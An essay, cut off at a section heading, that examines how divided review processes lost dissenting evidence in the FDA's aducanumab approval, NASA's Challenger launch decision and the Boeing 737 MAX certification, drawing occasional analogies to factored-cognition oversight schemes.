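Biogen ran two large trials of aducanumab, Studies 301 and 302, with the same design and about 1,640 patients in each. It stopped both in March 2019, after an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed. That analysis assumed the drug would work about equally well in each trial, but fuller data showed that it didn't. In Study 302, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. High-dose patients in Study 301 did slightly worse than those on the placebo.

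Kevin Krudys, the clinical reviewer, recommended approval. He found Study 302 exceptionally persuasive and thought Study 103, a smaller, earlier trial, supported it. He also thought Study 301's failure had plausible explanations. Its high-dose group happened to include more patients whose disease progressed very fast, and fewer of its patients had received a full course of the high dose. The clinical pharmacologists agreed. In their simulations, a useless drug almost never produced results like those of the three trials together.

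Tristan Massie, the statistical reviewer, recommended against approval. He argued that an after-the-fact search for explanations could not outweigh the planned result of a randomized trial, and that a small early study could not break the tie. His own exploratory analyses cast doubt on the explanations. For instance, leaving out three of the four patients who declined fastest did not change Study 301's result. The statisticians also criticized the simulations, which they said used a new definition of a false positive, adopted after the data were in, and left out several ways an ineffective drug could look successful.

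Aside from the argument over the simulations, the individual parts of the review were mostly sound. The manufacturing reviewers recommended approval, and the safety reviewers carefully described the main risk, which was swelling or small bleeds seen on the brain scans of 41% of high-dose patients. All three disciplines that assessed effectiveness agreed that Study 301 had failed, but they differed on how much its failure should count against Study 302.

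A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that. Suppose that each trial has a 90% chance of succeeding if the drug works and a 2.5% chance if it doesn't. One success is then 36 times as likely with a working drug as with a useless one (0.9 ÷ 0.025), and two successes are about 1,300 times as likely. But a failure is nearly ten times as likely with a useless drug, so one success and one failure favour the drug by only about 3.7 to 1. A reviewer who believes that the failure had some special cause can keep the ratio closer to 36 to 1. Even an expert can't tell which figure is right from Study 302 alone.

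The FDA took the question to 11 outside advisers in November 2020. They voted as follows:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard for Study 301, give strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103 give supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
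| In light of everything, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The first question is much like a subquestion in factored cognition. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that advisers were uneasy about being told to set the other trial aside. According to Citeline's *Biogen's Aducanumab Falls Hard At Panel Review*, they thought the successful trial could not be separated from the unsuccessful one. A person who receives only a subquestion cannot object in this way unless the system lets them send the question back.

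### How the statisticians lost contact

The FDA's staff later reviewed how the dispute had got so far. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce published that review with other records in *Aduhelm Investigation Food and Drug Administration Selected Investigation Documents* (2022). The review shows how a sensible division of labour gradually kept the two sides apart.

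Statisticians and clinical reviewers first worked together on whether stopping the trials early had made the data unusable, and decided that it hadn't. Around October 2019 the work turned to explaining Study 301, and the clinical team stopped inviting the statisticians to its working meetings with Biogen, since much of the analysis now concerned doses and their effects. Massie had already told an internal meeting of statisticians in September, which the clinical team did not attend, that the evidence fell short. The next month the FDA told Biogen that the data pointed towards full approval. The internal reviewers found no evidence that the two teams had discussed their conflicting conclusions at that point.

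The statisticians recalled that when Biogen applied in July 2020, Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, told them to focus on Study 302 and said they need not review Study 301. They reviewed both because they thought their job was to judge all the evidence. Dunn's office did not grasp how deeply the statisticians disagreed with it until about ten days before the advisers' briefing papers were due, though the statisticians said they had been raising the same problems in formal meetings all along. By then there was little time to take the dispute to more senior officials without delaying the advisers' meeting.

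Biogen also helped recombine the evidence. It wrote the briefing document jointly with the FDA, a format that cancer reviewers used when they agreed among themselves. Massie's dissent was in an appendix that began on page 246. In *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the Committee on Energy and Commerce counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between Biogen and the FDA in the year before the application. The FDA's internal reviewers considered this contact unusually extensive but appropriate for a disease with so few treatments. However, they called the joint document inappropriate when the agency's own disciplines disagreed.

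Somebody with authority over both the clinical and statistical teams needed to ask, a year earlier, whether Study 301 ruled out approval. More careful reports on each trial would not have fixed this. Massie's objections were available to anyone who asked for them, but the clinical team seems to have taken them as a statistician's usual discomfort with exploratory analysis. The person who coordinates a tree of subquestions also has to know which answers to compare.

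### Approval on different grounds

In spring 2021 an internal council of 15 senior officials heard from the clinical reviewers, pharmacologists and statisticians. Most members thought the evidence did not meet the standard for ordinary approval, and most recommended another trial. One senior official suggested accelerated approval instead, but the council did not discuss it further. Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit.

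The surrogate was the amount of amyloid plaque, the protein deposits in the brain that are a hallmark of Alzheimer's disease. Aducanumab clearly reduced plaque in all three trials. It was much less clear whether removing plaque helps patients, and officials disagreed again when they met in late April. Sylva Collins, who led the Office of Biostatistics, opposed any approval, according to Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval*. The FDA granted accelerated approval on June 7, 2021.

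Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021) defended the agency's decision in *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*. They accepted the advisers' conclusion that the clinical data were not enough on their own. But the law required only that a benefit be reasonably likely, and they thought it was. They cited other antibodies that target amyloid, for which removing more plaque was associated with better outcomes. Patients and families had also told the FDA that they would accept some uncertainty in exchange for earlier access. If the drug worked, patients who waited for another trial would lose mental abilities that no later treatment could restore.

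This is a reasonable argument for accelerated approval in general, but it did not end the dispute over the two trials. The FDA's memo cited a relationship between plaque removal and slower decline in every group of patients except the high-dose group in Study 301, which was the group that had caused the disagreement. Massie had found no compelling relationship between the two in individual patients. The pharmacologists replied that comparisons between individuals can mislead even when a relationship holds for groups. The new legal question included an easy part, whether the drug removed plaque, but answering the rest still required the disputed judgement about whether removing plaque was likely to slow decline.

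The FDA never asked the outside advisers about accelerated approval. In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, Dunn (2021) told them that the meeting had focused on clinical benefit and that the FDA had discussed the accelerated route earlier in the drug's development. The agency had listed that route as one of five options in June 2019, but the congressional staff found that it had considered ordinary approval for nine months and then switched to accelerated approval after about three weeks. Three advisers resigned in protest.

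The FDA occasionally overrules its advisers. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* compared 207 votes on first approvals from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's decisions. The two differed in 25 cases, and the FDA approved the drug in 20 of those.

Biogen first priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year, but few patients received it. Several large hospitals refused to use it, and in 2022 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before it produced a result, saying that it wanted to spend the money on other treatments. By then, lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid plaque, had slowed decline in a trial of about 1,800 people. That result makes the FDA's judgment that removing plaque was likely to help patients look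 better than it did in 2021, but it doesn't show that aducanumab works. The case therefore shows that the agency handled the disagreement between Krudys and Massie badly, but it doesn't settle which of them was right.

### Reviewers in one room

In June 2025 the FDA announced a scheme to decide on selected drugs within one or two months, instead of the usual six or more. A company that receives a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher can submit its application in stages and talk to reviewers more often. The scheme also adds a meeting modeled on a hospital tumor board, where specialists in different fields discuss one patient's cancer. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, review teams still form their own recommendations before they discuss them with a council of senior officials.

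Under the rules in FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026), the review team presents the issues it chooses and a preliminary recommendation to the council, which votes by simple majority. The director of the relevant FDA center, such as the one for drugs, considers the team's and the council's recommendations and must explain the final recommendation in writing. In the published record, the council counts as one more reviewing discipline.

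The added discussion can bring out things that written reports omit. People can question one another's assumptions in a meeting and discover that they meant different things by "supportive evidence". But under the scheme, reviewers mainly meet with their superiors, and only one or two weeks before the target date for a decision. The statisticians in the aducanumab case needed to be included in discussions a year earlier. They later suggested that a joint clinical and statistical review might have brought the two sides closer or at least summarized their differences better.

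Meetings lose information too. In 2021, Massie told the council discussing aducanumab that leaving out three of the four fast decliners made no difference to Study 301's result. According to the minutes, nobody discussed how selective that example was, although the background papers showed that the result was sensitive to fast decliners under a range of definitions. A written record let somebody notice this omission. MacGregor and colleagues worried for a similar reason about the FDA's move, before the voucher scheme, to publish one integrated review instead of separate reports from each discipline. An integrated review may force reviewers to reconcile their views, but it may also hide their earlier disagreements.

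A vote among senior officials adds little independent judgement if they all defer to the same person. The FDA's commissioner chairs the voucher council and moderates its discussion with the review team, but can't vote on whether a drug merits approval. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, points out that many of the members report directly to the commissioner (CSPI, 2026). It also notes that in April 2026 President Trump ordered the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and that the agency announced three such awards six days later. The vouchers affect how quickly the FDA reviews a drug but, under its rules, not the standard for approval. Congressman Jake Auchincloss has nevertheless complained that the programme is "shrouded in secrecy" (BioSpace, *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*).

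The FDA lists nine approvals under the scheme from December 2025 to mid-July 2026, including a gene therapy for hearing loss and a pill to lower cholesterol. This shows that the agency can approve some drugs under the new arrangement, but not that the joint meetings improve its decisions. Officials consider how complete an application is before they award a voucher, so these reviews should have been easier than most. It is also too early to look for safety problems. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, 36 of 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval later needed some safety action, but the median time to the first action was 2.2 years.

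More evidence may be slow to arrive. The FDA has awarded no new vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026, though the health department says the pilot is continuing (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). The agency also appears to have paused publishing its letters rejecting drugs (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). Without those letters, outsiders can compare the reviewers' reasoning with the final decision only for drugs that the FDA approved.

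## The readiness reviews before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Some NASA engineers had objected to the joint's design since 1977. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the joint, recommended waiting for warmer weather. The officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected, whereas the FDA's senior officials heard from the statisticians who opposed aducanumab before approving it.

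### Four levels of certification

NASA divided the shuttle by component, such as the boosters, the main engines and the orbiter that carried the crew. Before each flight, every component went through the flight readiness review, a chain of meetings that the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes in detail. The chain had four levels:

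- At Level IV, the contractor certified in writing that its component was ready. Thiokol did this for the booster motors from its plant in Utah.
- At Level III, project managers at NASA's field centers reviewed the contractor's case. Lawrence Mulloy managed the boosters at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. He reported to Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle projects office.
- At Level II, Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center in Houston, gathered the certificates for all the components.
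- At Level I, Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, chaired the final review about two weeks before launch.

A mission management team then dealt with anything new during the last two days.

Each level mostly certified a summary of what the level below had certified. Nobody could have read every test report on the shuttle, so the summaries had to leave things out. But the people who chose what to leave out had usually just decided that the component was safe. Once they had settled a doubt to their own satisfaction, it looked like a detail that the next level didn't need.

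### How damage became acceptable

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed hot gas inside each joint between segments, which NASA called a field joint, with the second ring as a backup for the first. In a 1977 test, Thiokol found that pressure made the joint open slightly instead of closing, which could loosen both rings, but it did not expect this to cause serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable". He wrote two further memos, which his branch chief signed, and the Rogers Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol apparently never received copies.

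In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as a single point of failure, meaning that one leak could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required such systems to have a backup, so headquarters waived this requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Managers at both Marshall and Thiokol still assumed that the backup would work in all but the worst cases. Several documents that tracked the problem still listed the old classification long after the change.

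The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it burned 0.053 inches into one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, the review for the next flight did not mention the damage. After damage occurred again in February 1984, Thiokol argued that it was acceptable. Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a ring had held pressure in the laboratory with 0.095 inches cut away. Marshall's problem report concluded that the damage was no constraint on future launches.

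That margin was about 5%. Later tests showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, so Mulloy could tell the commission that he had a safety factor of two and a half over the worst damage to any field joint. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman objected to this use of a safety factor. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed. Nobody knows how deep the next crack will go, so the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three.

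An inspection in June 1985 showed that the calculation was wrong for another kind of joint, the one at the booster's nozzle. On an April flight, hot gas had eroded the first ring by 0.171 inches and damaged the backup. The first ring had never sealed. The latest model had predicted a maximum erosion of 0.070 inches. NASA blamed a leak test that had used too little air pressure to reveal a bad seal, and raised the pressure. But the test itself contributed to the damage, because it blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings and hot gas reached them through those holes. The share of flights with nozzle damage rose from 12% at the original test pressure to 88% at the highest.

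Mulloy now placed a launch constraint on the boosters, a formal flag that reviewers had to address before each flight. He then waived it himself for six launches in a row before *Challenger*'s. NASA's rules required him to report constraints to Level II, but neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about this one. In December 1985 Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems closed, and Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problem although its task force was still looking for a fix. When asked why he had drafted the request, the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall staff then marked the problem closed, by mistake according to Mulloy, so nobody raised it as an open constraint in *Challenger*'s review.

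### From eighteen pages to one chart

The clearest warning about cold came from a launch in January 1985, when the joints were at 53°F, the lowest temperature of any flight until then. Soot had blown past the first ring in two field joints. Thiokol's engineers analysed the damage at length, but their account shrank as it went up:

| Review | What it heard about the O-rings |
|---|---|
| Marshall's shuttle projects office, February 1985 | 18 pages, which concluded that cold made a leak past the first ring more likely, that the next flight could behave the same way, and that this was acceptable |
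| Level I, later that month | One chart, which called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and did not mention temperature |
| Level I, before *Challenger*'s launch | Nothing |

The chart's recommendation to fly matched the one in the 18 pages. But "redundancy" contradicted how NASA itself had classified the joint for two years, as one whose backup might fail. A reader at Level I would have noticed the contradiction only by remembering that classification, and someone at the top of an HCH tree would have the same difficulty with a short answer from below.

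Warnings could also reach senior managers by other routes. In August 1985 managers from Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on every case of O-ring damage so far and recommended continuing to fly while they worked on a fix. The commission thought this briefing was detailed enough to have required action before the next flight, so lost information can't be the whole explanation. Neither the briefing nor the budget for new test hardware went through Aldrich at Level II. He should also have received a report of every anomaly, but Marshall did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly.

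Suppose a warning has a 90% chance of getting through each of three handovers. It then reaches the top 73% of the time, and if four independent routes each worked that well, all four would fail only about once in 185 cases. But NASA's routes tended to fail together, because most of them relied on information from Marshall's managers, who had already decided that erosion was acceptable.

### The teleconference of January 27

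On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. They raised their concern with Marshall in a first call at 5:45 p.m. Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, understood them to be recommending a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. Reinartz thought they had only raised some questions that needed looking into, and decided not to alert him.

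Three hours later, a second call linked Utah, Alabama and Florida, and Thiokol presented charts recommending against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's seal specialist, explained that cold rubber is stiff and might move too slowly to close the gap. In a bench test, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with the metal as the metal moved away, while a ring at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. But when someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that soot had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

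Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled at Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He also cited two tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty.

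Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers. Kilminster returned to the call, said the evidence was inconclusive and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

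Lund later said that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its motors were ready, and that evening had found itself trying to prove that they weren't. No engineer could have met that standard, since five of the joints held the next day, as Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly at the hearings. The two organizations' approvals also depended on each other. Marshall would not launch without Thiokol's agreement, and Thiokol's managers agreed after Marshall rejected their first answer.

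Around 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas that might keep ships from recovering the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings, which Mulloy considered a Level III matter that Level III had settled. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had resolved it. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers opposed the launch.

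### What the full record would have shown

During the teleconference, people compared the temperatures of the flights that had damaged field joints. Those seven flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. They left out the flights without damage, in the belief that these held no information about temperature. Cherry, in *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching note, shows the plot both ways, and the second version looks very different. By the commission's count, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, against three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. (That is a little too impressive, because it uses a dividing line chosen after looking at the data.)

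The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalysed the record in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), using the 23 earlier launches with usable data. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F, the temperature of *Challenger*'s joints. Waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk to about 2%. The 13% figure is rough because it extrapolates 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. Still, one person with all the data and a standard statistical method could have seen that the launch was far riskier than usual, though not proved that the joint would fail. At a 13% risk, the launch was likely to succeed, and if it had, later reviewers could have cited it as evidence that cold was safe.

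NASA's managers were not used to thinking about risk in this way. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. For the main engines, Marshall's engineers estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure, while the managers they reported to claimed 1 in 100,000. The 24 safe flights could hardly show which estimate was right, since a shuttle with a 1% risk of loss per flight would complete 24 flights safely about 79% of the time.

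Feynman found one part of the shuttle, its flight software, where standards had not slipped. Programmers checked the code line by line, then in modules, then as a whole. A separate group then tested the finished product as a suspicious customer would. Because this group worked on the software itself, it did not have to rely on the programmers' account of it. The group had found an unexpected error only about six times, and each time the staff studied how the mistake had arisen. Managers had recently suggested cutting these expensive tests.

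### Broken rules or obeyed ones

The commission blamed flawed decision-making and poor communication. It criticized Marshall's tendency to keep serious problems to itself, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. It thought the launch would probably not have gone ahead that day if the engineers' doubts had been clearly communicated to top officials.

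The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed the rules. Each time the O-rings in the booster joints came back damaged, engineers and managers compared the damage with what they had already accepted, found it a little worse and accepted that too. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The division of labour hid this pattern from people outside the booster project, who saw only brief conclusions in an enormous amount of paperwork. In her account, nobody needed to conceal the danger, because the people who knew the joints best had come to regard the damage as normal.

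An inspection on the morning of launch fits her account well. A crew checking the launch pad for ice measured about 8°F on the lower part of the right-hand booster, the one that failed. NASA had no launch rule about surface temperatures, so the crew did not report it. Mulloy's silence to Aldrich also followed the rules as he understood them. But the failure to report the launch constraint broke a written rule, and Aldrich testified that the August briefing had bypassed the official reporting channels.

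The two accounts suggest different repairs. If the commission was right, NASA needed to make sure that constraints, waivers and dissent reached every level. On Vaughan's account, that would mostly have produced more charts describing the risk as acceptable, and NASA needed people who had not taken part in the earlier acceptances to judge the evidence afresh. The events of 1985 support Vaughan, because headquarters heard a good deal and did nothing. But Lucas and the launch director both said that the facts they were missing the night before the launch would have changed their minds, which supports the commission.

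### Columbia and the case for a separate authority

After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the joint and reorganized its safety staff. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, and another seven astronauts. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and punctured the heat protection on a wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. Feynman had described the same step in 1986. He wrote that NASA had stopped counting cracks in the engines' turbine blades as failures and replaced cracked blades between flights. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

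Worries about the shuttle's heat protection were on record years before the accident, and NASA had not ignored them. In a chapter of the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a risk analyst recalls that NASA invited her to study parts of the shuttle in 1988, and that she chose the heat tiles because astronauts and the head of mission safety were worried about them.

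The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the causes of the *Challenger* accident had persisted. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. This body would have sole power to grant waivers from technical requirements, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Under that arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint, and Marshall could not have kept erosion out of the anomaly reports by calling it normal. The drawback is that engineers outside a project know less about its hardware than the people who work on it every day.

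### Dissent at NASA since then

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024 and briefly lost the ability to manoeuvre as it approached. After weeks of tests, NASA sent the capsule home empty that September, and the astronauts returned the following March in a SpaceX capsule. That was the cautious choice, and having another way home made it easier. In an investigation published in February 2026, NASA nevertheless severely criticised how it had reached its decisions.

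NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, and its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said this goal had influenced engineering decisions. According to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure*, investigators found that a hands-off contract had limited what NASA could learn about Starliner's development. Scientific American reports that staff outside Boeing and NASA's commercial crew office felt shut out of discussions and worried about access to data. NASA did not at first class the flight as a serious mishap, which Isaacman attributed to internal pressure to keep Boeing involved (ClickOrlando, 2026). In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) saw many of the problems he and his colleagues had found in their research on *Columbia*, where technical experts struggled to voice dissent.

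NASA handled disagreement more openly before Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon. On an uncrewed flight in 2022, chunks of the Orion capsule's heat shield broke away because gas could not escape from the material. NASA kept a nearly identical shield for the crewed flight and changed the path of re-entry to manage the heat. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield expert, wanted an uncrewed test of the new path first. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who served on the independent review team, called the shield a "deviant heat shield" in an interview that KEYT reported. He still thought NASA had done enough work to fly.

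In January 2026 Isaacman brought both critics together with NASA's engineers and the chair of the review team, and let two reporters watch. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe*, by one of the reporters, describes the meeting. The critics could question the people who had done the analysis, whereas Boisjoly never had a chance to question Moore or Aldrich. The engineers had also studied what would happen if large pieces of the shield came off entirely, according to Jatan.space's *Moon Monday #257*, so they had not simply assumed that the damage would stay within earlier limits.

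Isaacman said at the start of the meeting that he had already accepted the decision to fly, according to Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned despite heat shield questions*. The meeting could reassure the critics or expose a mistake, but the critics had no power to stop the launch. Camarda kept objecting, and told AccuWeather he had spent months trying to get NASA's leaders to heed his warnings.

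NASA cleared the shield for a launch on April 1, 2026. A safe return could not show that the decision was sound, since a shield with a 2% chance of failing would still bring its crew home 49 times in 50. The engineers' forecast is easier to test, because inspectors can compare it with the recovered shield. Howard Hu, who manages the Orion programme, said in National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* that he expected the shield to lose some charred material, but less than in 2022.

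## The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. On both flights, software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was sending it false readings. The facts about MCAS were scattered among designers, test pilots and training specialists, and nobody had the job of putting them together. At NASA, by contrast, warnings about the O-rings had weakened as they passed up a hierarchy.

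### Ninety-three plans for one aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an airliner by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer must show that the design meets each applicable rule, and the FAA must agree. Separate rules cover matters such as flight controls, cockpit warnings and the plane's behaviour near a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

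After the crashes, the transportation secretary appointed five experts to the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. According to its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), Boeing and the FAA split the work on the MAX into 93 certification plans. The FAA at first kept 58 for its own staff and left 35 to Boeing, then handed over more as it grew comfortable with the design. Information that Boeing provided early in the project strongly influenced which plans the FAA kept.

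Boeing's share went to a unit of about 1,500 Boeing employees, who acted as the FAA's representatives when they judged whether the company's designs met the rules. An FAA office of 45 people supervised them. The FAA had let Boeing employees do some of this work since the 1950s, and the Canadian and European regulators also delegate.

Engineers assess the safety of each system by listing the ways it can fail and rating the consequences from minor to catastrophic. The rating determines how rare the failure must be. A "major" failure can happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "hazardous" one at most about once in 10 million. A design that relies on one sensor may be acceptable if its failure is rated major, but not if it is rated hazardous.

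The MAX was an update of a plane that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, Boeing had to reassess only the parts it changed and the parts those changes affected. This saves much repeated work, but it leaves out unchanged parts that the changed parts rely on. MCAS relied on sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing had not changed the sensors and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the review, even though a false reading could now cause MCAS to move the tail.

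The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) recommended extending the rule to parts that affect a change. The review team had 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators. Its independent chair had led the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency.

### How MCAS grew

MCAS began as a small correction. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which made the control column feel too light in steep turns at high speed. MCAS made the column feel heavier by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees. This early version started only when the plane had a high angle of attack and was also pulling extra g-force, so one bad sensor could not set it off.

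During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the plane also handled badly near a stall at low speed. It extended MCAS to those conditions and dropped the g-force requirement, because there is no extra g-force in them. Slow air pushes less on the tail, so Boeing raised the limit on each tail movement to 2.5 degrees. One false reading could now trigger a movement four times as large as before.

Boeing counted on pilots to stop a false MCAS activation. FAA guidance for test pilots commonly assumed one second to recognize a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move it about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. The first version of MCAS would have reached its limit after about two seconds even if the pilot did nothing, but the second version could keep moving the stabilizer for more than nine seconds.

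The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four-second figure. In one NASA study, airline pilots took much longer to deal with abnormal events, even ones they expected.

A pilot could stop MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control column, but it started again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. Boeing concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would fully undo each one. But if MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees each time and a distracted pilot reverses only 1.5, the stabilizer is three degrees out of place after three activations. The captain of the Lion Air flight in Indonesia countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer. The first officer made shorter corrections, and the plane dived into the sea.

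Boeing's ratings depended on the same assumption about pilots. It rated a false activation as major in ordinary flight and hazardous only in extreme manoeuvres. It then assumed a one-in-1,000 chance that the plane would be in such a manoeuvre, so MCAS could fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the one-in-10-million limit. The review team thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation. Both crashes began during an ordinary climb after takeoff.

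### Which group knew what

Boeing last updated its safety assessment for Revision C of the software requirements, in which MCAS operated only at high speed. Revision D extended MCAS to low speeds, and the FAA certified the plane with Revision E. Boeing's engineers considered high speed the critical case, so they thought the assessment still covered MCAS.

Some FAA staff did know about the change. Courthouse News reports that the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that people involved in flight tests knew, but certification engineers and those who approved pilot training did not. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is a report by the committee's Democratic staff, and it added evidence from Boeing's internal records. Between them, the investigations show who held each fact before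 the first crash:

| Fact | Who knew | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS now worked at low speed and was much stronger | Boeing's designers, FAA flight-test staff | FAA certification engineers and training specialists |
| In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result catastrophic | Boeing engineers, including some who acted for the FAA | The FAA |
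| The alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most MAXs | Boeing, from 2017 | The FAA and the airlines |
| MCAS existed | Boeing, the FAA | Most airline pilots |

No one assessed the complete function, from the sensor through the software to the pilot. Boeing had an internal analysis of how failures could combine across systems, but for the angle-of-attack sensors it covered only the case in which one sensor was lost and the other gave false readings. Boeing already rated this case as catastrophic, so MCAS could not make the rating worse, and Boeing did not redo the analysis. The analysis therefore left out the much more likely case of false readings from one sensor alone. Europe's regulator had recommended that Boeing hand over this kind of analysis, but Boeing kept it internal.

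Boeing relied heavily on its chief pilot and test pilots to notice how systems interacted. This can work if they have a full description of each system, but the description of MCAS was spread over several documents.

According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in their final report. They criticized the reliance on one sensor but also found failures outside Boeing. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor by 21 degrees, and there was no good evidence that Lion Air's mechanics had tested it after installing it. The previous day's crew had survived the same fault by switching off the electric trim, but left that out of the plane's log.

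Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, named MCAS's repeated commands as the most probable cause. The NTSB agreed that MCAS played a central part but said the report did not adequately address the crew's response. The Ethiopian pilots did switch off the electric trim, as Boeing's procedure required, but by then the stabilizer was so far out of position and the plane so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. When they turned the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

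### A boundary nobody owned

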